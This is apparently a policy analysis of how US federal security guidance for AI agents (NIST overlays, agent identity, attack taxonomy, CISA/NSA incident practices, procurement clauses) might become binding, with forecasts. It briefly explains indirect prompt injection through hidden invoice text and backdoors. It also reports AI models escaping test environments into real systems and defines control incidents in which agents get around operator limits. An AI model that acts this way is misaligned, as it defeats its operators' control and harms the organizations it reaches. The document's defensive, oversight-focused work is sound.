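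Anthropic argues in its rehearing request that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. DoD's exclusion of Claude apparently still stood at the start of December, but Lin's ruling had struck down the government-wide ban and the order to contractors to cut all ties.

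### What the same buyer wants from a supplier

Section 1513 would make suppliers add safeguards, while the "any lawful use" term makes them remove limits. These demands are consistent in that both increase DoD's control over the product. Security requirements keep thieves and foreign governments from interfering with a model, and the usage term keeps the supplier from restricting it. A buyer has good reason to pay for safeguards that protect it from others, but much less reason to accept safeguards that protect other people from the buyer.

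One dispute doesn't show how every agency will behave. GSA pulled back a similar right of use after suppliers objected to its March draft, but Hegseth issued his instruction as an internal memorandum, without comparable public comment.

The usage term also skipped most of the usual steps between guidance and contract. Hegseth's demand needed no NIST publication, controls or assessors, and DoD began enforcing it against a supplier within weeks. Congress ordered the security framework by statute, and it draws on decades of technical guidance, but suppliers still have no deadline for complying with it.

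Anthropic had passed the government's cloud security assessments and received a Top Secret clearance, but DoD still designated it a security risk. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though it has an obvious interest in stressing the damage. Suppliers may conclude that refusing a contract term is more dangerous to their business than a weak security control.

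The exclusion also affects smaller companies. If the invoice firm had built its DoD product on Claude, it would have had to switch models by early September 2026, even though its agent drafts payment entries and has nothing to do with weapons or surveillance. It would also have had to rerun its 200 test invoices on the replacement.

DoD could address Anthropic's point about reliability without giving any supplier a veto. The team Congress created in Section 1533 could set a minimum level of performance for each military use, test models against it and refuse to deploy those that fail. Testing would not settle the dispute over surveillance, because a reliable model could do more harm there than an unreliable one.

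## Federal guidance on AI agent security as of December 2026

In early December 2026, an agency that wants suppliers to secure their AI agents has few good documents to cite. NIST has sought public input on agents, started a standards program, proposed a project on agent identity and drafted a taxonomy of attacks. It has not yet listed a draft set of agent controls that an assessor could check. The main finished guidance is in two documents that security agencies issued jointly in May and October, and both are voluntary.

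### How an agent goes wrong

The invoice agent from the earlier examples needs access before it can work, and the quickest way for the finance office to provide it is to let the agent use a clerk's login. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of 27 August 2026, describes this as common. The agent then has all of the clerk's authority, including authority it doesn't need for invoices, and the log records everything it does under the clerk's name. If a payment is misdirected, nobody can tell from the log whether the clerk or the agent was responsible.

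A fraudster might send an invoice with a line of tiny text telling the reader to change the supplier's bank details. A clerk would probably report it. A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it reads as text, so an AI agent may treat the line as an instruction from the finance office. The agent already has a password, so the fraudster doesn't need to steal one. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

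Agents can also cause damage without an attacker. NIST warns that an agent with broad access may use unexpected tools or data and cause unintended damage, and that even a tightly restricted agent may find a forgotten password and use it to gain more access. Asking a person to approve each step becomes less effective when there are many requests, because people start clicking "allow" without reading them.

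### Questions, then a standards program

On 8 January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* and asked developers, deployers and security researchers to respond by 9 March. The request covered only agents that make lasting changes outside their own system, which excluded ordinary chatbots. It did not cover criminals' use of agents to attack others.

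NIST divided the new risks into three classes. In the first, an attacker corrupts what a model learns from or reads, as the fraudster did with the invoice. In the second, an attacker plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour they can trigger later. The third covers models that nobody has tampered with but that still pursue the wrong goal. For example, an agent told to empty the invoice queue might delete the invoices. NIST included these cases only where the behaviour threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability, the same limits that shape SP 800-53.

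Some of NIST's questions would matter to a small supplier, such as what information a company that builds an agent needs from the company that trained the model, and how well anyone can undo an agent's unwanted actions. The thirty-person invoice firm would benefit from an answer to the first question, since it has little power to make its model supplier disclose anything. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), published in May, summarizes the replies. It may guide NIST's later work, but it contains nothing that a contracting officer could require of a supplier.

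NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), from ANSI, which coordinates private standards in the United States, lists the initiative's three strands: industry-led standards, open-source protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity. The initiative is meant to promote agents as well as secure them. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* states its aims as wide adoption "with confidence" and American dominance of the technology.

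NIST promised guidelines and other results in the following months, but its plan would leave much of the standard-writing to industry. Industry standards could still become requirements, because the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies where practical instead of inventing their own. If industry agreed on a standard for identifying agents, an agency could cite it in a contract without waiting for NIST to publish an equivalent.

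### An identity for each agent

The most practical work so far deals with the shared login. On 5 February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. The center works with companies to show how existing standards can solve security problems. The public could comment until 2 April, and the August post drew on those comments.

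In that post, NIST recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, all tied to the person or system that operates it. It also warns against the permanent access keys that developers often give agents to get a demonstration running. Anyone who copies such a key can use it, and developers often leave keys in configuration files and logs. A safer credential expires quickly and allows only the access the task requires. Standards for issuing such credentials already exist, but NIST expects them to need further development for agents.

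The post also recommended a draft NIST report on managing access tokens, the digital passes that software presents in place of a password. On 15 September NIST (2026) announced that it had finalized guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse, which appear to be the final version of that draft. The guidelines apply to much more than AI, but they are among the few finished NIST recommendations that a buyer of agents could put in a contract today.

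A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), followed on 27 October. The project has not yet produced its planned NIST publications.

One reader correctly replied to the August post that permissions control which systems an agent can reach, but not what it does there. An invoice agent with its own identity and narrow permissions could still invent a total. But the finance office would know that the agent had made the entry, and a fraudster who took control of it could reach only the few systems the agent needs. These are good reasons to adopt the advice, even though it solves only part of the problem.

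Federal agencies may already have to follow some of the guidance that applies to AI agents. An agency that runs an agent under a clerk's login arguably breaks FIPS 200's rule on tracing actions to individual users, regardless of what NIST publishes about agents. Yet in August 2026, Doug Cossa, an intelligence official, said that the government had no unified system for identifying AI agents across agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

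### A draft profile and a list of attacks

NIST's draft AI profile of the Cybersecurity Framework (IR 8596) is for organizations of any kind. NIST released a preliminary version in December 2025 and discussed it at a workshop in January 2026. The profile covers securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and protecting against attackers who use AI. An organization could use it to set security priorities for its agents, but it is as hard to turn into a contract term as the framework itself.

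*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), numbered SP 2400-102, is a narrower document that classifies attacks. The draft was published on 9 November and is open for comment until 18 December. It continues an earlier NIST series on attacks against AI, but NIST (2026) describes the new edition as focused on attacks on agents, with a separate index for those attacks. NIST intends it for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems.

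A taxonomy lets other documents refer to attacks precisely, but it doesn't itself require anyone to defend against them. A contract could require a supplier to test its agent against particular entries in the index, which is much clearer than a promise to resist "adversarial inputs". NIST also plans to build its control overlays from the taxonomy.

### The planned overlays

An SP 800-53 overlay for agents would be the closest thing to a ready-made requirement that NIST has planned, because agencies already use the SP 800-53 catalog and assessors know how to check its controls. NIST proposed a series of overlays for AI in a concept paper on 14 August 2025. Until autumn 2026, it called the project Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS).

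On 20 October 2026 NIST renamed the project COSIS, Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems. An executive order of 29 September, Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence, requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". NIST did not change documents it had already issued, so a supplier has to search under both names to find everything on the project. The center that asked about agents in January is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

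NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five use cases. The table adds the volume NIST has planned for each and examples, mostly from Digital Health Insights.

| Use case | Example | Planned volume |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive AI | A system that screens job applicants' résumés | IR 8605A |
| Generative AI | An assistant that writes text or makes images | IR 8605B |
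| Controls for AI developers | A company that trains a model | IR 8605C |
| Single agent | A coding assistant that acts by itself inside a company's systems | IR 8605D |
| Multiple agents | Several agents that divide up a complex task | IR 8605D |

An introductory volume, IR 8605, will explain the method. NIST (2026) set out this plan in January in an annotated outline, the closest thing to an overlay it has released. NIST planned to publish the volumes in numerical order, with agents last.

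That order is defensible because organizations have used predictive AI for much longer. But agencies will get the agent overlay last, even though an agent with a clerk's login can do more damage than a program that ranks résumés for a person to read.

NIST planned to issue drafts of the introduction and the predictive volume by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 June. Drafts of the other volumes would follow through 2026 and 2027, and NIST would finish the series in 2027, "pending available resources".

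NIST's overlay project is behind schedule. In early December, its page listed no public draft of any volume, five months after the first two were due. The newest overlay text there was the January outline, which covers predictive AI. NIST does not explain the delay on the page.

NIST could still finish in 2027, but that looks optimistic. It would have about thirteen months to draft five volumes, take comments and revise them. The comment periods would take up little of that time, since NIST allowed 60 days for its January questions, 56 for the identity paper and 39 for the taxonomy. The delays have been in the drafting, and NIST also planned to keep refining the earlier drafts while it released the later ones.

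To build an overlay, NIST starts from the attacks in its taxonomy, matches each one to controls, and tailors those controls to the use case. It also identifies the controls it assumes the organization already has, though these can still appear in the overlay. Each entry would show which attack the control addresses, which stage of the system's life it applies to, and whether it is already in the moderate baseline.

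The outline's worked example is AC-6, least privilege. NIST adds guidance that the organization should identify the minimum access that "users, services, models, and pipelines" need for a predictive system to work. An agent version would presumably also have to cover tools, because an agent's access depends partly on which programs it can start.

The outline includes a sample table of eleven controls and enhancements. NIST leaves their required wording unchanged, adds explanatory discussion to all eleven, and suggests a value for a blank in one, the control on vulnerability scanning. In SP 800-53, the discussion explains a control but adds no requirements. If the agent overlay followed the same pattern, adopting it would add little to what an agency is already required to do, although its assessors would have a better idea of what to look for.

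An overlay can also select controls that the baselines leave out. One candidate on NIST's longer list is an enhancement called "predictable behavior", which requires a system to respond to invalid input in a documented way and isn't currently in any baseline. It could require the firm to document that the invoice agent flags an unreadable total for a person, and an assessor could test this with fifty bad invoices. NIST has also invited suggestions for controls that SP 800-53 doesn't yet contain.

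NIST assumes that an organization using an overlay has rated its system moderate and implemented the moderate baseline. The invoice agent meets this assumption. But if an agency rated another agent low, the overlay could omit safeguards the agency had never put in place. In January, NIST asked for comments on the assumption and said it intended to revisit it.

The overlays will also draw on SP 800-218A, the supplement on secure AI development, so some of its advice could become controls for AI developers. Like other overlays, each volume will be voluntary until someone with authority over a system adopts it.

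### Joint advice from the security agencies

On 1 May 2026, CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* (CISA, 2026). It is for organizations that use agents, so it fits the finance office better than most of NIST's work. In *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), Crowell & Moring advised clients to expect more compliance demands, including from US procurement, and to keep records of how they reduce the risks. The firm sells compliance advice, but good records would help a supplier whichever document an agency eventually cites.

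NIST's center, the NSA and CISA released the second joint document on 16 October. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that it followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their AI models had left test environments and broken into real organizations' systems. Johnson calls the document the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance for the environments in which companies test AI models.

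NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is meant to help developers prevent, prepare for and respond to incidents in which an AI system does something that nobody intended or authorized. It is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it may also apply to those that deploy such agents. Its ten practices fall into five stages.

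| Stage | What the organization should do |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical limits on agents and get staff ready for incidents |
| Detect | Watch for unexpected activity, and test and protect the monitoring itself |
| Respond | Preserve and study the evidence, and stop the activity |
| Recover | Check and strengthen containment before restarting agents |
| Report | Work with those affected, notify the government and inform the public |

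The agencies also define a new kind of event, the control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that no one instructed it to take and that get around limits its operator has set. If the invoice agent approved a payment on its own, despite a rule against it, that could be a control incident. If a fraudster's hidden text caused the approval, the agencies would treat the approval as instructed, so the text would not count as the primary cause of a control incident.

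This distinction is useful to a developer because the two failures have different remedies, but it would cause problems in a contract. An agency that required suppliers to report only control incidents might never learn that an outsider had hijacked an agent, unless another clause on ordinary cyber incidents covered the hijacking. That clause could miss a control incident that breaches no computer system, such as an unauthorized movement of a physical machine.

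Four days later, the NSA strongly encouraged "all organizations utilizing SI" to adopt the practices, and singled out people who protect national security systems in the Department of War and the defence industry (NSA, 2026). The document itself is mainly about training and testing the most capable agents, so a small defence supplier could reasonably wonder whether the encouragement applies to it. The encouragement creates no duty to adopt the practices, whether or not it covers such suppliers.

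NIST may add some of this material to a more durable document, SP 800-61, its general guide to responding to cyber incidents. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a NIST bulletin of 2 November, announced a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST lists an update to SP 800-61 as future work. Many organizations that would never read a document about training frontier models already use that guide.

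### Voluntary arrangements with developers

The administration has so far avoided requiring developers to get permission for new models. A June 2026 executive order covers early government access to models but disclaims any licensing scheme. In September, the AI industry reached a voluntary accord. Neither arrangement makes a supplier's payment depend on meeting specified security terms, as a contract clause would. An agency could bind its own suppliers by making early access, or a promise from the accord, a condition of purchase.

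On 14 October, two days before the joint practices appeared, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to mandate federal AI safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). The practices recommended independent outside evaluators but left companies free not to use them.

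### What could make each document binding

Several existing instruments could cite this guidance. The table lists the most plausible one for each item. These entries show where a citation is legally possible and don't imply that an agency plans to make one.

| Item | Status in early December 2026 | Instrument that could cite it today |
|---|---|---|
| January request and May summary | Complete | None, since neither sets requirements |
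| AI Agent Standards Initiative | In progress | An agency contract, for any standard that industry finishes |
| Agent identity project | Concept paper and two posts | An agency's conditions for an authorization to operate |
| Token guidelines | Final | A clause in a single contract |
| AI profile, IR 8596 | Draft | An agency's own policy under Executive Order 13800 |
| Attack taxonomy, SP 2400-102 | Draft, open for comment | A contract term requiring tests against named attacks |
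| Agent overlay, IR 8605D | No draft listed | None yet; later, an agency head's stricter standards under section 11331 |
| May guidance on adopting agents | Final | A CISA directive to civilian agencies |
| October practices | Final, version 1.0 | A DFARS clause under Section 1513 |
| June order on early access | Disclaims licensing | A condition in an agency's contract |
| September industry accord | Voluntary | A condition in an agency's contract |

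GSA could act faster than the table suggests. Its AI clause already covers agents, and GSA could add a reference to the token guidelines or the October practices through another class deviation. DoD has the clearest instruction from Congress, but Section 1513 points it towards NIST's SP 800 series, which doesn't include the October practices.

A document's form also affects whether a contract can cite it safely. The October practices have a date, a version and a document number, so a supplier could tell exactly what it was agreeing to. NIST's blog posts are much less suitable because NIST can edit them at any time. It modified the page with the October identity post the day after publishing it. A draft is somewhat better because its text is fixed, but a supplier that agreed to follow the November taxonomy could find within months that NIST had reorganized the index its contract cited.

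An agency that needs safeguards now can take them directly from SP 800-53. It can require the invoice firm to give the agent its own account, limit that account's privileges under AC-6 and keep a log. An assessor can check all of this without an overlay. The catalog is much less useful for deciding how often an agent can obey a fraudster's hidden text and still pass the assessment.

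## What the cases have in common and what they predict for agent guidance

Contracting officers can already write advice on AI agents into individual contracts, but no federal instrument yet imposes that advice on suppliers as a group. The earlier cases give some idea of how long it might take for one to do so. In the table below, each count starts in the month the government published the guidance, except in the two AI cases, which began with policy instead of technical advice. Those counts start with OMB's purchasing memorandum of April 2025 and the defence act of December 2025.

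| Case and starting month | Months to first binding text | Months to outside checking | Instrument | Triggering event | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53, February 2005 | 13 | None needed; inspectors general already reviewed agencies | Federal standard (FIPS 200) | A 2002 statute | In force for agencies |
| FedRAMP controls, January 2012 | −1, because the order came first | About 5 | OMB memorandum, later a statute | Agencies repeated each other's cloud assessments | In force, and moving to 20x |
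| Cybersecurity Framework, February 2014 | 39, for agencies only | 51, for agencies only | Executive order | A new president wanted agencies to follow the government's own advice | Optional for most suppliers |
| SP 800-171, June 2015 | 2 | 125 | DFARS clause | Foreign attempts to steal defence data | Clause in force, outside assessments suspended |
| SP 800-218, February 2022 | 7 | Never | OMB memorandum | The SolarWinds breach | Withdrawn after 47 months |
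| GSA's AI clause, April 2025 | 18 | None yet, though agencies may test | Class deviation | White House orders on buying AI | In force |
| Defence AI security, December 2025 | None after 12 | None | Statute, with DFARS rules to follow | Congress's concern about theft and tampering | No duty on suppliers yet |

The arithmetic for two of the rows is as follows:

- NIST published SP 800-171 in June 2015, and DoD's clause followed in August, two months later. Certification entered contracts in November 2025, 10 years and 5 months after publication: 10 × 12 + 5 = 125.
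- NIST published SP 800-218 in February 2022. OMB required it in September, seven months later, and withdrew the requirement in January 2026, 3 years and 11 months after publication: 3 × 12 + 11 = 47.

Both rows make the requirements look more effective than they were. In month 125, DoD mostly asked contractors to assess themselves, and it suspended outside assessments before they were due to become routine in month 137. OMB bound agencies in month 7, but the first deadline for suppliers' signatures came in month 28. The requirement covered all the intended software for only 16 months.

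The median time from publication to a binding text is 13 months, but that is a poor forecast for NIST's agent overlay because in the quick cases somebody had arranged to use the guidance before NIST finished it. Congress ordered minimum standards for agencies more than two years before SP 800-53 appeared. DoD already had a clause on contractors' computers that it could rewrite. President Biden's 2021 order gave OMB 30 days from the release of NIST's software guidance to start requiring it. Nobody had made a similar commitment for the Cybersecurity Framework, which took 39 months to bind agencies and has never bound suppliers in general.

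For AI agents, the closest equivalent to a standing order is Section 1513, the defence act's provision on AI security, which applies only to defence suppliers and has no deadline. No such order backs the overlays, so the Framework may be a better precedent for them than SP 800-171.

### Six conditions, seven cases

Several conditions could plausibly explain why some guidance becomes binding. The next table tests six of them.

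| Condition | SP 800-53 | FedRAMP | Cybersecurity Framework | SP 800-171 and CMMC | Software attestation | GSA clause | Section 1513 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing legal power | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Text an assessor can check | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Not written |
| A public failure | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| A buyer suppliers can't ignore | Not needed | Yes | Not used | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
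| Enough assessors | Yes | Mostly | No | No | None planned at first | No | No |
| Tolerable cost for small firms | Mostly unaffected | No | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Unknown |

In every case, the government already had the legal power to make the guidance binding. That power is probably necessary, but it can't explain why the cases turned out differently. For example, the president could have required agencies to follow the Cybersecurity Framework on the day NIST released it.

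Unlike the Framework, SP 800-53 and SP 800-171 contain text that an assessor can check. But GSA's clause became compulsory even though it relies on terms such as "best efforts". Some of its other terms are more exact. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a contractor must report a material violation within 72 hours, and the clause overrides any conflicting terms of service. An agency can evidently impose vague text, but the text may be hard to enforce, and nobody has yet tested whether it is.

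Only software attestation clearly followed a single public failure, the SolarWinds breach, and it is the only one of the seven requirements that the government has completely withdrawn. One case can't show that requirements created in a crisis are short-lived. CMMC followed a slower kind of failure. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that DoD's inspector general reviewed 10 research contractors in 2022 and found all of them in violation of NIST's standards.

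In every case where suppliers took on duties, the buyer was powerful. Even so, Anthropic refused a term that DoD considered essential and accepted exclusion instead. Most suppliers of AI agents are much smaller and could not afford exclusion.

Assessor numbers and small-firm costs have had little effect on whether guidance becomes binding, but more on whether the government keeps checking compliance. CSIS reports that CMMC had 92 assessment organizations and 633 certified assessors by late 2025. GAO warned that DoD had not shown it could meet demand for assessments, and that issuing waivers to cover the shortage would defeat the program's purpose.

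The cost argument against CMMC was weaker than DoD made it sound. DoD had estimated that a small company would spend about $102,000 on its first outside assessment, including about $31,000 for the assessor. The $102,000 is about a sixth of the Small Business Administration's estimate of total compliance costs, roughly $594,000. Most of the rest pays for safeguards that contractors have been required to have since 2017. CSIS likewise complains that some critics confuse the cost of an assessment with the larger cost of meeting the standard.

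The replies to DoD's request for advice seem to support CSIS. *CMMC Pause*, by the security firm Hive Systems, recounts Federal News Network's reporting on internal DoD summaries of 997 responses, 509 of them from the defence industry. Respondents often blamed software licences, specialized systems, documentation and confusion about which information needed protection. Some also blamed the assessors' fees.

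Some providers have spent far more than $102,000 to get a FedRAMP authorization, yet the program is still running. The most likely reason is its smaller scale. FedRAMP certifies several hundred services, and many of their owners can recover the cost from several agencies, while CMMC would have reached tens of thousands of firms that already had defence work to lose. Firms that FedRAMP keeps out have no federal contracts to lose and probably complain less effectively.

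In both reversals of 2026, the government stopped requiring proof of compliance but kept the guidance. Only DoD's contractors still had to comply, because their contracts already required it.

These patterns are tentative because six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways and there are only seven cases, so several explanations will fit equally well. The cases also aren't independent, since FedRAMP and SP 800-171 both derive from SP 800-53. They are well known partly because most of them became binding, while NIST has published many other documents that no agency ever required. A fair test would draw a random sample from all NIST documents and would probably find that few become binding, which is a reason to keep the forecasts below modest.

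### A smaller scheme in Britain

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme is an example of a government asking for much less. It covers five basic technical controls, including limits on users' access and prompt software updates. Some government contracts have required it since 2014. To get the standard certificate, a company answers a questionnaire that a certification body reviews. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor tests the company's systems.

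Between April 2024 and March 2025, certification bodies issued 37,298 standard certificates and 11,950 Plus certificates, 19 per cent more in total than a year earlier, according to NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure*, from the country's National Cyber Security Centre. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), which a vendor compiled from official data, counts 46,245 standard certificates in the year to June 2026, of which 15,185 went on to Plus. Uptake depends heavily on size:

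| Employer | Certificates as a share of UK businesses of that size |
|---|---|
| Large | About 52% |
| Medium | 24% |
| Small | 7.4% |
| Micro | 1.4% |

After more than a decade of use in contracts, the scheme still misses nearly all of the smallest firms. Most of them presumably never bid for the contracts that require it. Guidance on AI agents that spreads only through procurement would probably miss them too.

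The UK government's published summary of its favourable evaluation, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, reports that certification protects organizations of all sizes, including larger ones that already use other standards. At the scheme's tenth anniversary, the cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, said that certified organizations were 92 per cent less likely to make an insurance claim. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* contrasted that with record levels of cyberattacks in the country.

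Neither figure shows whether the scheme works. The 92 per cent surely overstates the effect of certification, because careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate and would probably make fewer claims even without one. The national attack figures are also weak evidence against the scheme, because most businesses have no certificate.

The numbers are more useful as evidence of assessor capacity. British assessors completed 15,185 tested certifications in a year. With about 80,000 firms on a three-year cycle, CMMC would eventually have needed about 26,700 outside assessments a year, each covering 110 requirements instead of the British scheme's five controls. An agency that wants independent checks on AI agents might find enough assessors if it began with a few safeguards, such as separate accounts, minimum access, logs and a way to revoke the agent's access quickly.

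### Will the 2026 incidents speed things up?

Some lawyers expected agent guidance to become binding quickly even before this summer, when AI models broke out of test environments and into real organizations' systems. National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), published in February, predicted guidance for particular sectors by the end of the year and adoption by regulators in 2027. It argued that voluntary standards become market expectations, then compliance rules, and finally evidence in negligence lawsuits.

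The article's main precedent is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which it says appeared in executive orders, state laws and federal procurement requirements within 18 months. The claim about procurement is weak. OMB encouraged agencies to borrow from the framework but didn't require it, and GSA, in its March draft, asked only for documents consistent with it. An official can cite a document without requiring anyone to follow it. The article is more convincing on lawsuits. A court could treat NIST's advice as the standard of reasonable care, and the thirty-person firm with the invoice-reading agent might then be liable for ignoring it, even if no agency had yet written it into a contract.

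The SolarWinds breach gives a rough measure of how quickly a scandal can lead to a binding requirement. The breach became public in December 2020. Even though the Biden administration wanted the requirement, the president's order came 5 months after the disclosure, OMB's memorandum after 21 months, and the first deadline for signatures after 42. The same intervals, counted from August 2026, would put an order in January 2027, a memorandum in May 2028, and the first deadline for signatures in February 2030.

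The response to the 2026 incidents has so far been voluntary, with an industry accord in September and the security agencies' practices in October. The agencies' practices would be easier to put into a contract than anything that existed before the incidents. The incidents have therefore shortened the time from problem to published advice, but not yet the time from advice to binding requirement.

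### Does the administration reject mandates?

Strong evidence from the past 18 months supports the opposing view. President Trump cancelled the planned checks on software attestations, OMB withdrew the attestations, and DoD suspended outside certification. The June order on advanced AI fits the same pattern. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary, reports that the White House postponed a signing ceremony in May over worries about American competitiveness. The White House then cut the government's proposed review period for new models from 90 days to 30 and left participation voluntary.

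But the same administration made GSA's AI clause compulsory and excluded Anthropic from defence work for refusing "any lawful use", so it readily imposes terms on suppliers when it wants the result. The June order is consistent with this. It rules out a mandatory licence or permit for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing models, but the passage Taft quotes doesn't cover what the government may demand as a customer. The order also required CISA to issue binding directives to civilian agencies within 30 days to speed up their cyber defence. Taft suggests that the order's classified tests of models' hacking abilities could later inform procurement standards.

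This administration may therefore still bind suppliers in some ways, but it probably won't pay for independent proof or make small firms pay for it. Any requirement for AI agents that arrives before January 2029, when President Trump's term ends, will probably rely on suppliers' own statements and on tests the agencies choose to run. A new third-party assessment scheme for agents, outside FedRAMP, has perhaps a 5 per cent chance of becoming compulsory by then. That figure and the others below are the author's judgment.

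### The Congress that sits from January 2027

Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and will set the agenda from January, but a bill still needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house. The president could easily block a stand-alone law on AI agents, and most such bills fail long before reaching a president.

The annual defence bill is harder to block because both parties want it to pass. Lawfare, a national security law site, says most federal AI legislation enacted since late 2022 has passed as part of it. The fiscal 2026 act contained nearly two dozen AI provisions, and the fiscal 2027 drafts include some on AI procurement, according to the Institute for Law & AI, a research group. The fiscal 2027 bill was still unfinished when Cooper and Burke compared the two chambers' versions in mid-October. If the outgoing Congress doesn't finish the bill by early January,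 it lapses and the new majority can start again. Otherwise, the first defence bill that Democrats write will probably become law around December 2027.

Congress could speed up agent requirements without creating new ones. It could set a deadline for Section 1513 and fund NIST's work on the overlays, whose schedule depends on "available resources", although the new Congress's first full-year budget would start only in October 2027. Its committees can demand the status update that DoD owed them in June and ask why none of the overlays has appeared. Hearings don't bind suppliers, but officials who expect to testify about a missing document have a reason to finish it. There is also some Republican support, as Senator Rounds joined Senator Cantwell in October in asking for mandatory safety standards.

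### The forecast, route by route

Each probability below is the chance that, by the end of 2028, an instrument of the kind named will require a whole class of suppliers or systems to follow federal guidance written for AI agents. An instrument counts whether it cites the guidance or copies its substance. Single contracts don't count, because some contracting officer will almost certainly cite a document on agents before then.

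| Route | Next dated step | Earliest plausible binding date | What would stop it | Probability (author's judgment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 overlay, through agency authorization | 18 December 2026: comments close on the attack taxonomy that NIST will build on | Early 2028 | More delay at NIST, or agencies that treat the overlay as optional reading | 40% |
| FedRAMP | June 2027: last new applications under Rev5 | Late 2027 | FedRAMP's effort to shorten its requirements | 25% |
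| GSA clause or FAR rule | None; GSA has set no date for rulemaking | August 2027 for the clause, after 2028 for the FAR | Suppliers' objections and the FAR Council's backlog | 25% |
| Defence rules under Section 1513 | June 2027: a related DoD framework for assessing AI models is due | Late 2027, by class deviation | The cost test, or an unfinished review of CMMC | 20% |
| New statute | January 2027: the new Congress meets | Late 2028 | A veto, or slow rulemaking afterwards | 10% |

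**Overlays** are the most likely route because an agency head can impose one alone, using the power to set stricter standards for that agency's systems. This route needs no new contract clause for systems that agencies run or that contractors run for them. NIST has about an even chance of finishing the agent volume by the middle of 2028. If it does, there is perhaps a 70 per cent chance that at least one large agency will make it compulsory within six months, which gives 0.5 × 0.7 = 35 per cent. Adding five points for the chance that an agency adopts a draft brings the estimate to 40 per cent. A public draft of the agent volume by next summer would raise it to about 60 per cent. If none has appeared by the end of 2027, it should fall to about 15 per cent. OMB could also order every agency to adopt the overlay, as it did with software guidance in 2022, but in 2026 it has been moving away from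 such mandates.

FedRAMP can change its own rules without a rulemaking, it already has assessors, and many of the products it certifies will contain agents. But 20x is meant to replace long lists of controls with fewer, broader outcomes, and FedRAMP's staff could reasonably decide that the existing indicators on access and logging cover agents well enough. An agent could then face sound security checks without any new guidance becoming binding.

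Agent guidance could become binding through the GSA clause or a FAR rule. GSA took 227 days to get from its first published draft to a compulsory clause. If it began a similar revision in early January 2027 and took as long, the new text could bind suppliers in August 2027. The clause already covers agents, so GSA would only have to add a reference to the guidance. The main reason to doubt that it will is that its 2026 revisions mostly narrowed suppliers' duties and left out NIST's technical advice. GSA has also promised a public comment period, when suppliers could object to any addition.

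There is only about a 3 per cent chance of a FAR rule by the end of 2028, though one would reach almost every executive agency. The FAR Council is still turning its rewrite of the whole FAR into formal rules. In October, Federal News Network reported that industry and legal experts were urging the council to set standards for AI in procurement, which suggests that no rule was close.

CMMC began with a defence act in December 2019 and entered contracts 71 months later, in November 2025. At that pace, Section 1513's AI requirements would enter contracts in November 2031. DoD can move much faster by class deviation, and in 2015 it took two months to require SP 800-171. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) notes that the assessment framework under Section 1533 must include security requirements and is due in June 2027. That would be a natural time to issue contract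 terms as well.

DoD also has to decide what to do with CMMC, which Section 1513 directs it to build on where feasible. Hive Systems lists a narrower restart of Phase II and a move to Revision 3 of SP 800-171 among the task force's options, none of which DoD had approved by 30 October. DoD may also be considering a shorter list of requirements, since Davis Wright Tremaine reports that it had asked contractors which of those in SP 800-171 meaningfully reduce risk. CSIS expects CMMC to return "in one form or another". Until it does, DoD has little reason to extend it to AI. There is perhaps a 40 per cent chance that DoD will impose some AI security duty under Section 1513 by the end of 2028. There is perhaps a 20 per cent chance that it will impose one that includes guidance on agents, because the section mainly concerns protecting models and data from theft and tampering.

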